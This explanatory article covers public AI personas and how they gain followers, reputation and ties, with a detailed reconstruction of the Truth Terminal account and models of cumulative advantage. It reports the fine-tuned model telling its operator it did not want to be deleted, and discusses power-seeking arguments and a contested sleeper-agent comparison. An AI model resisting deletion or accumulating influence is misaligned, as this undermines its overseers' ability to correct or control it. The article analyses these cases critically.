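# AI personas that build followings, reputation and trust on public platforms

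## What a public AI persona is and what it can accumulate

Lil Miquela, whose full name is Miquela Sousa, is a computer-generated young woman who has appeared in Instagram posts about fashion, music and pop culture since April 2016. The account had 2.2 million followers in October 2026 (Duran San Juan, *Cuáles son las 10 de creadoras de contenido hechas con IA*, 2026), five years after the company that created Miquela changed hands.

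An AI persona is a named public character whose words, pictures or voice come partly or wholly from software, and which an audience follows over months or years. Miquela is an early example. Some personas advertise clothes, others trade jokes and opinions, and a few have attracted large sums of money. The division of work between the software and the people running the account varies widely. This matters to researchers who worry that an AI system could one day gain influence of its own through a public following.

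### The layers behind the name

The persona is only the character, meaning its name, face, manner and backstory. A model, which is a trained AI system, generates the persona's text, images or video. A model becomes an agent when software connects it to a platform so that it can read a feed, write posts and answer replies over many steps. The account is the registered identity on the platform, which holds the name, posting history and follower list. The operator is the person or company that holds the passwords, pays the bills and can start, stop or edit the persona.

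Any of these can change while the others stay the same. According to *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026), Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou created Miquela and ran the character through Brud, a Los Angeles start-up, until Dapper Labs, a digital-collectibles company, bought Brud in October 2021. The technology has also changed since artists built the first virtual characters in 3D modelling software and rendered them frame by frame. Most operators now adapt an image model using reference pictures to keep the face consistent across hundreds of posts.

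| Layer | Who controls it | What happens to the following if someone replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The operator, who writes the character | The follower list survives, but people came for the old character and may leave |
| Model | Its developer trains it; the operator chooses it | Followers mostly stay if face and voice remain recognisable |
| Agent software | The operator or a software supplier | Followers notice little unless the persona's stored memories go too |
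| Account | The platform, which can suspend it; the operator holds the login | The following stays behind, and a new account starts with none |
| Operator | Whoever owns the name and the passwords, and can sell them | Followers may never notice; Miquela's account outlasted a sale |

A change of model is the hardest of these to predict. *Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for long-lived agents, draws on studies of people who had talked with one chatbot over a long period. Such users grow attached to a consistent identity and feel a loss when a model update disrupts it. Those conversations were private, whereas most followers of a public persona only watch. Their relationship with it is parasocial, which means they feel close to a public figure who does not know them. How much a new model disturbs that bond depends on the persona's continuity, or whatever makes it count as the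 same persona over time. The account, memory, style and operator can all contribute.

### Who decides what to post

*The Influence Evolution* (Muñoz and Pericàs Riera, 2025), a brief for the German Council on Foreign Relations, places AI personas along two dimensions: how much people control them, and how openly. The two are independent, since an operator who scripts every word can either admit it or hide it. The first dimension is the one that matters for judging the AI's own contribution, and the simplest test is who decides what gets posted.

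A virtual influencer is a computer-generated character, usually scripted, that posts as if it were a human creator. People decide what it does. A Barcelona agency, The Clueless, created Aitana López, whom followers know as a 25-year-old gamer and fitness enthusiast from the city. Muñoz and Pericàs Riera describe how the agency's staff design and manage everything about the character. Software makes the pictures, and a language model may draft captions or replies to messages, but employees decide what Aitana does.

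An operator can also let a model write freely and then choose what to publish, as Andy Ayrey did with Truth Terminal, an account on X. If a model produces a hundred drafts and a person posts five, the model wrote every published word, but the person's taste still does a good deal to shape the character that followers come to know.

Agents that post by themselves remove this filter, because nobody approves each post. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, owners set up their agents, which then return on a schedule to read, post and vote. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of the site, found that agents posted more after one of their posts had drawn many upvotes, and that their writing then moved away from the persona in their own profiles. The audience there is mostly other agents. Neuro-sama is a comparable case with a human audience. It is an animated character that streams games and conversation,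 and a language model produces its speech live. It has about a million followers on Twitch, although the channel is named after Vedal, the pseudonymous British programmer who built Neuro-sama.

Muñoz and Pericàs Riera wrote in May 2025 that no fully AI-generated influencer existed yet, because every digital persona still depended on human oversight and creative direction. Neuro-sama had already been on air for more than two years, but they set a demanding standard, under which an agent must also study its own engagement figures, change its content to match and negotiate sponsorships by email.

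The remaining kind is the official chatbot account. Grok, the chatbot on X, replies in public under its own name when users tag it. Rijo notes that Meta launched 28 AI characters in September 2023 for use on its own services. No employee reads each reply before it appears, but the company behind the account writes the instructions, trains the model and owns the platform. It therefore controls every layer in the table above, which is true of almost no other persona.

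Outsiders often cannot tell from a persona's feed how much of the work AI does. The makers of FN Meka, a virtual rapper with more than 10 million TikTok followers, said that AI generated the music and lyrics. Kyle the Hooligan, a Houston rapper, later said that he had been the anonymous voice. Operators have reason to exaggerate the AI's share when novelty attracts followers and to hide it when realism does, so their accounts of who does what deserve some suspicion.

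### Audience, reputation and ties as resources

An audience is the people, or other agents, who regularly see what an account posts. It is usually measured by follower count, which can be badly wrong. Lu do Magalu, a character that the Brazilian retailer Magazine Luiza runs, has 9.7 million Instagram followers, more than any other virtual influencer. Duran San Juan found that the most popular of its recent posts had 609 likes, or one for every 16,000 followers. The latest video from Alex Cooper, a human podcast host with 7.9 million followers, had 137,000 likes, or one for every 58. Likes are also a crude measure, and this compares only a handful of posts, but the size of the gap suggests that most of Lu's followers no longer see the posts or no longer care about them.

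Reputation is what others believe about how a named party will behave, based on its record. It differs from an audience, since a persona can be famous without anyone trusting it with money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as capital because it attracts future business. The model gives reputation a level, F, for how favourable the record is, and a maturity, M, for how much evidence supports it. A function v(F, M) gives the volume of business that customers entrust to an agent. Raising F or M never lowers v, so a perfect score from three customers should bring in no more work than the same score from three thousand, and usually less. The model was made for agents that sell services, but it applies fairly well to a persona whose record sponsors or donors check before paying. It applies less well to one that people follow for jokes.

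Social ties are the third resource. The standard account comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used the term social capital for the resources that people can draw on through a lasting network of mutual acquaintance and recognition. In *The Forms of Capital* (1986), he argued that the amount of social capital someone holds depends on how many connections they can actually mobilise and how much capital each of those connections has. On this account, ten contacts with money, skills or audiences of their own can be worth more to a persona than ten thousand people who only scroll past its posts.

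None of this is material, but it makes later aims easier to achieve. To release a song, hire a programmer and spread a rumour, an unknown account has to buy advertising, pay the market rate and persuade strangers, while an account with an attentive audience can ask for help and some people will give it for free. Bourdieu adds that money buys some goods immediately, but others come only through relationships that were established long before they were needed and maintained as if for their own sake. Turning such relationships back into money takes time and sometimes fails, because the other side may be ungrateful. Attention can be turned into money much faster when an asset's price depends almost entirely on it, as with a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke or trend.

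Ties also need constant upkeep, which Bourdieu describes as an unending series of exchanges that take time and energy. This effort yields more for people who already have more capital, because others seek out the well known, who end up "known to more people than they know". Social scientists call the wider pattern, in which those who already have attention receive more of it, cumulative advantage.

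An AI agent can answer every reply at all hours for very little money, which no human celebrity can do. It is less clear whether those answers create the same obligations as a person's would. In Bourdieu's account, a gift creates gratitude partly because the giver visibly spent time and care on it, and a follower who knows that a reply cost a fraction of a cent may feel that they owe nothing. Most followers also lack the mutual acquaintance that Bourdieu's definition of social capital requires. A large following is perhaps best seen as a potential source of social capital, which the persona actually has only with the few people who would act when asked.

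### How these resources differ from money and passwords

A persona's audience, reputation and ties exist in other people's beliefs, which attach to its name. They differ in this way from money in a wallet, which stays there whatever anyone thinks of its owner, and from a password, which works for whoever types it. A person who copied the model, prompts and reference pictures behind Miquela could produce perfect Miquela posts but would have no followers. A persona's formula is therefore much easier to copy than its following. Tones (2026), in *Instagram se ha llenado de influencers creados con IA*, reported on a wave of AI influencers on Instagram with the same outlandish haircut and millions of followers. Each of those accounts still had to gather its own followers.

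A thief who steals the password can address every follower, but the followers' trust in the persona lasts only until they notice the theft. That trust is fragile even without a theft. Although a scandal doesn't by itself empty a bank account, one exposed lie can change what thousands of people think of a persona in an afternoon.

An operator can also deliberately sacrifice its reputation for profit. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, an agent may at any point take part of the value that customers have entrusted to it, lose its standing and start again from a poorer position, perhaps under a new name. Reputation keeps the agent honest only while the future income it would lose, plus the direct cost of returning to business and any financial penalty, exceeds what it could take. That condition often fails where new identities are cheap and a new record grows quickly. A long record attracts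 trust, which also raises the amount its holder could steal.

### Why AI safety writers take an interest

The interest comes from an argument about goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone counteracts them. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that only plays chess. It needs computing power to run and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the name "instrumental convergence thesis" to the general claim that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A good reputation fits this description because, as Bostrom observed, an agent may miss good deals if potential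 partners cannot trust it. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists social influence among useful resources, alongside money and computing power. The thesis is contested. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the usefulness of power for many goals does not show that agents will pursue it, or how far they would go. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but possibly little predictive value. Whether or not the thesis holds, an agent that starts afresh with each task has nowhere to store a reputation, and Nie and colleagues write that for such an agent "every interaction starts from zero".

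More and more agents retain some state over time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, includes permissions, credentials, standing commitments and social state in what persists, along with memory. An agent can have some of these without the others. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates an agent's memory of past encounters from its lasting permission to act, and finds much better evidence that agents can finish limited tasks than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months. A persona's following needs neither kind of persistence in the model. It depends on the account, which the operator controls, and on what followers remember and think of the persona, which is how Miquela's could last ten years.

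## The Truth Terminal account, step by step

Truth Terminal posts obscene jokes, memes and musings about its own existence in the voice of an AI. It became famous in October 2024 through a story that an AI had taken $50,000 from the investor Marc Andreessen, launched a cryptocurrency and made a fortune. Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, corrected the central claim that week, reporting in *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* that neither the AI nor its operator, Andy Ayrey, had created the coin. The events began seven months earlier, and people made decisions at nearly every stage.

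### Two copies of Claude and a joke religion

Ayrey, an artist and web designer from rural New Zealand, spent his evenings in early 2024 talking to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model. According to Blake Dodge, who interviewed him for the online magazine Pirate Wires, Ayrey would bring up a subject such as consciousness and gently push the model further until its replies became very strange. To get his evenings back, he wrote a script that made two copies of Claude talk to each other. He gave one a prompt full of ideas about self-awareness and the other a prompt to imitate a computer, which stopped it from acting like its usual helpful assistant.

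According to *Truth Terminal: A Reconstruction of Events*, a timeline on the forum LessWrong, Ayrey first tweeted about the results on 17 March 2024 and opened a website for them, Infinite Backrooms, two days later. His instructions invited the models to let their imagination run, gave them a keyboard command as a "safeword" and promised that he would step in if things became dangerous, but he never did. He also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, so many conversations became nonsense. According to a correction at the end of the timeline, Ayrey had only given these copies of Claude long, odd prompts, some of which other copies of Claude had helped to write. The timeline had originally described them as fine-tuned, meaning that further training had changed the model itself.

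The site eventually held more than 9,000 conversations. Ayrey told Dodge that about a third of them drifted towards Hindu, Taoist or Buddhist ideas. In one, the two copies invented a religion based on "goatse", an obscene photograph that pranksters on the early web used to trick people into opening, and wrote scripture for it. Ayrey thought the joke would spread. He picked this conversation and others like it from the archive and, with the help of another copy of Claude, wrote a paper on AI-generated religions with the "Goatse Gospel" as its case study.

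### Training the model, and an error in the code

Ayrey next wanted a model that talked like him to converse endlessly with Claude. He started from Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download and train further. This further training, called fine-tuning, adjusts a model to better predict example texts, so whatever appears most often in the examples comes to dominate what the model writes.

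Ayrey told Dodge that he made a mistake in the code that assembled these examples. The code oversampled the moments when something he had typed made Claude refuse, so they made up most of the training data. He had hoped for a copy of his curious and reflective side, but got a crude provocateur that reminded him of himself as a teenager on internet forums. Ayrey is the only source for this explanation, though it is consistent with the account's output. If he is right, the personality that people later found so funny was an unintended result of how the code sampled his own words.

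Accounts of the training data differ. The *Truth Terminal* reconstruction describes it as about 500 of the most bizarre Infinite Backrooms conversations, plus the paper. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey told Agnew it was "maybe 500 megabytes". If both figures were right, each conversation would be about as long as a novel, so someone may have confused the number of conversations with the number of megabytes. Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, a profile on a website about the Solana blockchain, reports that the data also included Ayrey's journal entries and brainstorming sessions, citing a December 2024 TechCrunch article. That material could account for part of the difference.

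The model's version is also uncertain. Both the LessWrong timeline and Solana Compass name Llama 3.1, but Meta released that version on 23 July 2024, five weeks after the account's first post. Either the version number is wrong, or Ayrey switched to Llama 3.1 after an earlier model had written the first weeks of posts, including the exchange with Andreessen.

When Ayrey first switched the model on, it wrote that it did not want him to delete it. He said in a podcast interview that he then decided to play a gullible researcher whom a language model manipulates into doing its bidding. He put it on a chat server with other bots and then gave it an account on X.

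Truth Terminal's first post went out on 17 June 2024, according to the LessWrong timeline. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, also reports that Truth Terminal posted and Ayrey replied that day. Dodge dates the model's creation and the opening of the account to July, while The Information, a technology news site, reports that Ayrey released the bot in the spring. The June date is the most reliable because it is based on the posts themselves.

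### How a post reaches the public

The software around the model simulates a computer terminal. To post, the model types "twitter post" followed by the text in quotation marks. The software also shows it a reminder, in capitals, that it sometimes gets stuck on one train of thought and should always go back to Twitter. Ayrey later connected the model to a program he calls World Interface. He told the BBC that the program lets the model run its own computer, browse the web and talk to other AIs.

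The LessWrong timeline describes the account as posting autonomously from June, but Ayrey has described a process in which the model cannot publish anything by itself. Solana Compass reports what he told the BBC in October 2025, which amounts to this loop:

1. The model reads its feed on X.
2. It drafts possible replies.
3. Ayrey reads the drafts, and if one looks harmful he asks the model for more.
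4. He chooses the draft that best matches what the model seems to want, and approves it for posting.

He compared the job to handling "a very poorly behaved dog". The arrangement predated 2025. X's users had described it on 20 October 2024 in a Community Note, a correction that they write and attach to a misleading post. According to the copy preserved by the Birdwatch Archive (2024), the bot writes its own content and its human creator curates and posts it.

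Ayrey's choices also affect how a draft develops. He told Agnew that he selects branches of the model's output, generates completions from them and works towards novelty. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the same starting text can lead to many continuations. The one Ayrey picks becomes part of the text that the model continues from. If he chose among five continuations at each of four steps, he would have picked one path out of 625, and the result could be far from what the model typically writes.

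The fourth step also depends on Ayrey's idea of what the model wants. Fabian Stelzer, a cognitive scientist, told the BBC that today's models have no desires when nobody is prompting them. If that is right, Ayrey is judging which draft is most in character, which is a reasonable way to edit a persona but makes him a co-author.

### Andreessen's $50,000

For its first 18 days the account posted general thoughts and light jokes. On 5 July, according to the *Truth Terminal* reconstruction, it announced that it was switching its main source of information from X to a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive humour. Nobody has confirmed that the model could read the site. The account posted cruder material that night. On 8 July a user's question included the phrase "deep shitposts", and about three hours later the account first mentioned goatse. From then on, it described promoting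 the "Goatse Singularity" as its purpose.

Ayrey had trained the model on the Goatse Gospel, so the subject was likely to come up once the conversation turned to something related. It then kept coming back because the model was reading its own posts and the replies to them. The LessWrong timeline treats this change as an example of a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. The comparison is weak because researchers use the term mainly for models that someone has deliberately trained to behave differently when a particular signal appears, and no one has identified such a signal here.

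Truth Terminal had only a few dozen followers before Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, began to follow it, according to The Information. Ayrey had posted a picture of what the model said it would do with $5 million. Andreessen responded on 8 July by calling for Truth Terminal to be freed, and then negotiated with the account in public. In its replies, the model proposed making a film about the Goatse Singularity and launching a cryptocurrency. It also asked for a new processor, "AI tunings" and financial security, and, according to Solana Compass, a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen offered $50,000 in Bitcoin without conditions. The account accepted, on condition that it could keep making fart jokes, writing poetry and thinking about the singularity.

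Protos dates the grant to 9 July and says the money went to a wallet whose address the account had tweeted. The LessWrong timeline calls it Ayrey's wallet. Both descriptions can be true, because the model could only produce text for Ayrey to approve, so someone else had to hold the wallet's keys. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported that Ayrey confirmed the payment and that Conor Grogan of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offered to help set up a secure wallet. In Protos' view, Andreessen knew he was giving money to Ayrey, and both men played up the AI's independence because it made a better story.

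The grant brought the account a lot of attention, an early example of the cumulative advantage described above. Dodge writes that Truth Terminal gained 8,000 followers in its first week online. That is hard to reconcile with the few dozen followers it had three weeks after its first post, unless Dodge counts from about when Andreessen arrived.

### GOAT and the endorsement

Over the next three months the account mostly repeated its jokes and prophecies. It mentioned plans for a token of its own, $TRUTH, in a single tweet. The episode that made it famous then took a little over three hours. The *Truth Terminal* reconstruction gives these times, without a time zone:

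| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October, 22:11 | Truth Terminal posts about an invented species, "Goatseus Maximus" |
| 10 October, 23:17 | A user links the account to a newly created memecoin of almost the same name, with the ticker GOAT |
| 11 October, 01:16 | Ayrey asks Truth Terminal whether it endorses the coin and would buy any |
| 11 October, 01:28 | Truth Terminal endorses it |

A still-unidentified person had made the coin on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create one with almost no effort. The Information wrote that the bot promoted the coin without prompting from Ayrey, and Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called the endorsement an apparently independent choice. The timeline contradicts both, since the bot endorsed the coin in answer to a question Ayrey had asked 12 minutes earlier.

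Ayrey's own account gives him a larger part. Solana Compass reports that he told the BBC he asked the model several times whether it backed the coin, got a yes each time, and then approved the tweet. Asking repeatedly was sensible because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single yes might have been a fluke. If the model were equally likely to answer yes or no, it would give five yeses in a row about 3% of the time. If it answered yes nine times in ten, it would do so 59% of the time. Ayrey has not said how many times he asked, but an unbroken run suggests that the model was much more likely to answer yes than no.

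The model had been producing goatse jokes for months, and the question was about a coin named after its latest one, so its approval doesn't show that it had judged the coin on its merits. Asking about other coins as well, including some unrelated to its jokes, would have been a better test. Later events suggest that its approval was easy to win. On 21 October it briefly endorsed another coin, $Russell, whose price rose 30% within hours. Dodge reports that it once tweeted about a token because another account had threatened to throw the model into a bathtub with a microwave.

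### Why a $1 billion coin is not $1 billion

GOAT's market value had passed $150 million by the Monday after the endorsement and $225 million by the Tuesday, according to Protos. The Information reported a value above $500 million within ten days. On 22 October, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) were still using a figure of $300 million in *Truth Terminal – The AI Bot That Became a Crypto Millionaire*, a podcast from Andreessen's firm, perhaps because they had recorded it some days earlier. Dodge puts the peak at $1.3 billion, while Solana Compass reports only that GOAT passed $1 billion before falling sharply.

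A coin's market value is the price of the most recent trade multiplied by the number of coins in existence. There are about a billion GOAT, so a price of 30 cents gives a market value of $300 million, even if only a few thousand dollars changed hands at that price. Buyers have not put in $300 million in total, and holders could not get that much by selling all their coins.

What they could take out depends on how much money is waiting to buy. Many memecoins trade through a pool, a reserve of coins and money from which software buys and sells automatically. In the commonest design, the number of coins in the pool, T, multiplied by the amount of money in it, D, stays constant during a trade. Ignoring fees, someone who sells t coins to the pool receives:

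D × t / (T + t)

Suppose a pool holds 20 million coins and $6 million, which makes the price 30 cents. A holder with another 20 million coins has coins worth $6 million at that price. If the holder sells them all to the pool, they get $3 million and the price falls to 7.5 cents, which cuts the coin's total market value from $300 million to $75 million. If every holder sold at once, together they would get less than $6 million. These numbers are invented, and GOAT constantly had new buyers, but a large holder of any memecoin faces the same problem.

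Truth Terminal's share of GOAT was also small. Ayrey put its holding, which had come as gifts, at about 1.25 million tokens. That was about 0.125% of the supply, worth $375,000 at 30 cents each.

### Gifts, Fartcoin and a hack

The AI's fortune came from gifts of coins, not from trading with Andreessen's Bitcoin. Fans and scammers created thousands of coins in the bot's honour and sent some to its wallet, hoping the visibility would raise the price. Ayrey wrote at the time that he had no idea what was going on but loved it.

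The most valuable of these coins was Fartcoin. Solana Compass, citing the cryptocurrency news site Decrypt, traces it to an Infinite Backrooms conversation in which Truth Terminal listed ways to raise money and picked that name as its favourite. Unknown traders found the conversation and launched the coin. According to Dodge, Fartcoin reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025, more than GOAT ever reached.

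The published figures for the account's following and holdings come from different sources and measure different things, but together they show the rough scale.

| Date | Followers on X | Holdings on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Early July 2024 | A few dozen (The Information) | $50,000 grant in Bitcoin |
| October 2024 | 63,400 (the Daily Dot) | More than $500,000 in the week after the endorsement (Blockworks); more than $1 million in GOAT alone (Agnew) |
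| Early 2025 | About 250,000 (Pirate Wires) | Peak of more than $66 million (Solana Compass) |

The Daily Dot's figure comes from Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become...* The BBC reported the $66 million figure, which came from the blockchain data company Dune. Almost all of the wallet's value was in memecoins, so selling them could not have raised close to that much cash.

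On 29 October 2024, attackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a fake "Infinite Backrooms" token. His account was enough for the scam because traders already looked to him for news about Truth Terminal. The attackers made about $600,000 before the token's price collapsed, according to a report in The Block that Solana Compass cites. Ayrey told Dodge that the culprit was a man in Australia who gambled the money away in online casinos. The attackers never got into Truth Terminal's own account or wallets, but the team moved the funds to new wallets afterwards. Ayrey eventually added a filter that reduced the model's contact with cryptocurrency accounts.

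### Who did what

The viral story gave nearly all the credit to the AI. Separating the contributions gives a different picture.

| Stage | The models | Ayrey | Donors and traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The religion | Two copies of Claude invented it | Wrote the script, picked out the conversation, wrote the paper | Passed extracts around on X |
| The persona's manner | Llama imitated its training data | Supplied the data and made the coding error | No part |
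| The posts | Drafted the words | Built the set-up and chose what to publish | Supplied replies that the model read |
| The grant | Wrote the requests and the acceptance | Publicised the wish list and received the money | Andreessen offered and paid |
| GOAT | Invented the species and said yes when asked | Asked the question and approved the answer | Created the coin and set its price |
| The holdings | Attracted gifts through the posts | Controlled the wallets, later with a council | Sent the coins |

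The models contributed text, and some of it mattered a great deal. One model invented Goatseus Maximus without being told to, and GOAT would not have existed in that form otherwise. Ayrey could have stopped the endorsement by not publishing one draft, and traders could have ignored GOAT, as they do most new coins.

It is harder to say whether the model was pursuing money. The evidence of a strategy is poor, even though the model listed a cryptocurrency among its plans in July and had a wallet full of coins by October. In the months between, it mostly told jokes and barely mentioned the idea, and then strangers made the coin and gave some of it away. A later section discusses whether such a following could still give an AI system power.

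### The foundation and the account in late 2026

By December 2024, moving the funds required approval from Ayrey and other members of a Truth Terminal council, according to the TechCrunch report that Solana Compass cites. In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation. According to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16 as Truth Terminal Dumps Fartcoin for Goatseus Maximus*, it would hold all the intellectual property and wallets connected with Truth Terminal, with a council of people acting as its agents and advocates. Dodge says the foundation lets the AI enter into contracts through human custodians. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reported that the foundation had enough money to hire staff, make grants and buy computing equipment.

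To avoid disturbing the market, Ayrey and a finance committee sold some Fartcoin privately to an anonymous buyer, who had to agree not to resell it in a way that would move the price. The sale went through on 21 January. Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, valued it at $25 million and reported that Fartcoin fell 13% in a day after the news came out. Other things may have contributed to the fall.

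The committee put part of the proceeds into GOAT, whose price rose by 16%. CoinGape mentions another large holder who swapped $1.2 million of Fartcoin for 3.07 million GOAT, or about 39 cents each. At that price, GOAT's total value was about $390 million, already less than a third of Dodge's peak figure.

The legal status of the foundation, the Truth Collective, remains unclear. Solana Compass describes it as a non-profit that Ayrey set up in early 2025, but in October 2025 the BBC was still calling it a planned non-profit that would own the wallets and intellectual property until the law allows an AI to own things. The project's wiki lists this "legal container" as in progress and legal personhood for the AI as a long-term goal. Ayrey may have set up a legal body in January 2025 but not yet transferred everything it was supposed to hold.

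The most recent description of the project is the Solana Compass profile, which is undated but later than the BBC interview. Truth Terminal still posts on X, and Ayrey still approves what goes out. A small council controls the wallet, whose value is far below its peak, though Solana Compass gives no current total. Ayrey runs the persona through a laboratory called Upward Spiral Research, which had funding from two venture capital firms and a private backer, according to the BBC. The laboratory is now building Loria, an open-source tool for conversations between people and AI agents, which it plans to use for a second version of the Infinite Backrooms.

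## How an AI account gains an audience

Truth Terminal's following grew rapidly after Andreessen found the account. Most new accounts never get that kind of attention. Quality partly explains why some accounts are large and others small, but some would still grow much larger than others even if all were equally good.

### Followers attract followers

In the simplest model of cumulative advantage, people arrive one at a time and each follows one account. The chance that each new person picks a given account equals that account's share of all followers so far. This is a sensible first guess, since an account with twice as many followers has twice as many people who might share its posts.

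If accounts A, B and C have 10, 10 and 20 followers, the next person picks C with a probability of 20/40, or one half. C is then equally likely to have 20 or 21 of the 41 followers. The average is 20.5/41, so C's expected share is still one half. The same calculation works for A and B and for everyone who arrives later, so on average the shares stay at 25%, 25% and 50% however long the process runs.

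A single run rarely matches the average, however. The third row below gives one plausible result.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 (25%) | 10 (25%) | 20 (50%) |
| After 40 more followers, on average | 20 (25%) | 20 (25%) | 40 (50%) |
| After 40 more followers, in one run | 26 (32.5%) | 16 (20%) | 38 (47.5%) |
| Expected after another 1,000, continuing that run | 351 (32.5%) | 216 (20%) | 513 (47.5%) |

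A and B started with the same number of followers, and luck alone put A ten ahead. By the last row, A's expected lead is 135. The model has no tendency to close this gap, because the expected shares now stay at their new values. Each new follower also changes the shares less as the total grows. One more follower raises A's share by almost two percentage points at the start, but by only about 0.02 points once A has 1,000 of 4,000 followers. If the process ran many times, A's final share would fall between 13% and 39% in about 19 runs out of 20.

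Luck matters even more for accounts that start with fewer followers. If two accounts begin with one follower each, every possible final split of followers between them is equally likely.

The model doesn't lead to one account dominating, because that would require popularity to count for more than its proportional share. If the chance of gaining a follower were proportional to the square of the follower count, C's chance at the start would be 400/600, or two thirds, and eventually one account, most likely C, would take almost every new follower. A platform that shows people the most popular accounts first could have this effect.

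Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) proved in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* that an account's growth alone is not enough to tell whether it had luck or talent. The two-account version of the model produces the same patterns as one in which each account has a fixed appeal, set at random at the beginning, and past success has no influence. They also showed that any data that fits an explanation based on fixed differences fits one based on reinforcement. It is therefore impossible to work out from Truth Terminal's follower curve how much people liked the jokes. Researchers can get around this problem by giving some people or products early success at random and measuring the effect.

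### Experiments with human audiences

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to a site where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the band and song names. The rest also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. To run the same contest eight times, the researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

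They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. This is the average difference in download share between two songs picked at random (possibly the same song twice), divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song out of many has all the downloads. The three accounts with 10, 10 and 20 followers have a Gini coefficient of 0.17.

Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts, and the winners differed from one world to another. Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity in the group without counts as a measure of its quality. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a random grid and then in a single list with the most downloaded song at the top. The ranked list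 made success more unequal and harder to predict.

Salganik and Watts later tested false popularity with 12,207 participants in *Leading the Herd Astray*. They reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Real websites offer more ways than a laboratory market for an early lead to grow or fade. In 2014 Arnout van de Rijt and three other sociologists gave early support to randomly chosen projects, reviews, editors and petitions on four websites. *success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes the design and the Kickstarter results. The percentages for Epinions and Wikipedia come from a summary by the State University of New York, and those for petitions come from a follow-up, *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016).

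| Website | Sample | Early support | Later success without it | Later success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new projects | A donation | 39% found another donor | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 77% rated "very helpful" within two weeks | 90% |
| Wikipedia | 521 highly productive editors | An award | 31% won another within five months | 40% |
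| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 more signatures on average | 2.32 |

The Kickstarter effect is large, and the average number of later donations also rose, from 1.11 to 2.49. But additional support did not bring proportional gains. In a further test that Healy quotes, 32% of projects without a gift found a donor, compared with 74% of those given one donation and 87% of those given four. The difference between one and four was small enough to be due to chance. For a new persona, this suggests that gaining the first follower matters much more than any later increase of the same size, and that an operator who keeps buying followers will soon get little for the money.

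The difference for petitions was also small enough to be chance, so van de Rijt and colleagues tried again with 400 petitions of their own, all about economic inequality. They gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from real supporters. Not counting people who signed several of the petitions, those that started with 59 signatures gained an average of 0.81 more, compared with 0.47 for those that started with 5. The effect was real but tiny, since it took about 150 initial signatures to gain one extra.

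The design helps to explain this result, because the researchers kept every petition well below the number of signatures needed to appear on the site's homepage or its list of popular petitions. They therefore measured only the effect of seeing a bigger number, without the extra exposure that a bigger number usually brings. The ranked list of songs produced stronger results, which suggests that an early lead helps mainly by putting something in front of more people. The researchers add that the signatures came from strangers, and that support from friends would probably have counted for more.

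### What AI changes

AI makes it much cheaper to compete for an audience. *Your Favorite Creator Isn't Real* (Moore, 2026) gives a rare set of figures from an operator. Olivia Moore, who works at Andreessen Horowitz, created Janie, a fictional 19-year-old going through sorority recruitment at the University of Alabama. ChatGPT made the first picture and helped with the scripts, and video models did the rest. Moore spent half an hour a day and $100 in credits, and within a week Janie had 1,300 TikTok followers and tens of thousands of views per video. Moore's firm invests in AI and has reasons to tell encouraging stories about it, but a claim of 1,300 followers is modest enough to be believable.

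A low price also lets an operator try many characters at once. If each new character has a 1% chance of catching on, an operator with 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success. This calculation assumes that the characters succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful if they look alike and compete for the same viewers. At Moore's prices, the credits for 100 characters would cost $10,000. Labour is a bigger obstacle, since 100 characters at half an hour each would take 50 hours a day. The strategy therefore depends on agents that can write the prompts and run the accounts, as well as on cheap video.

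When one account out of 100 gains an audience, outsiders see that account and not the 99 that failed, so they can easily overestimate how good the operator or the software is at attracting people.

An agent's constant replies may keep existing followers interested, but they can only reach people who have already noticed the account.

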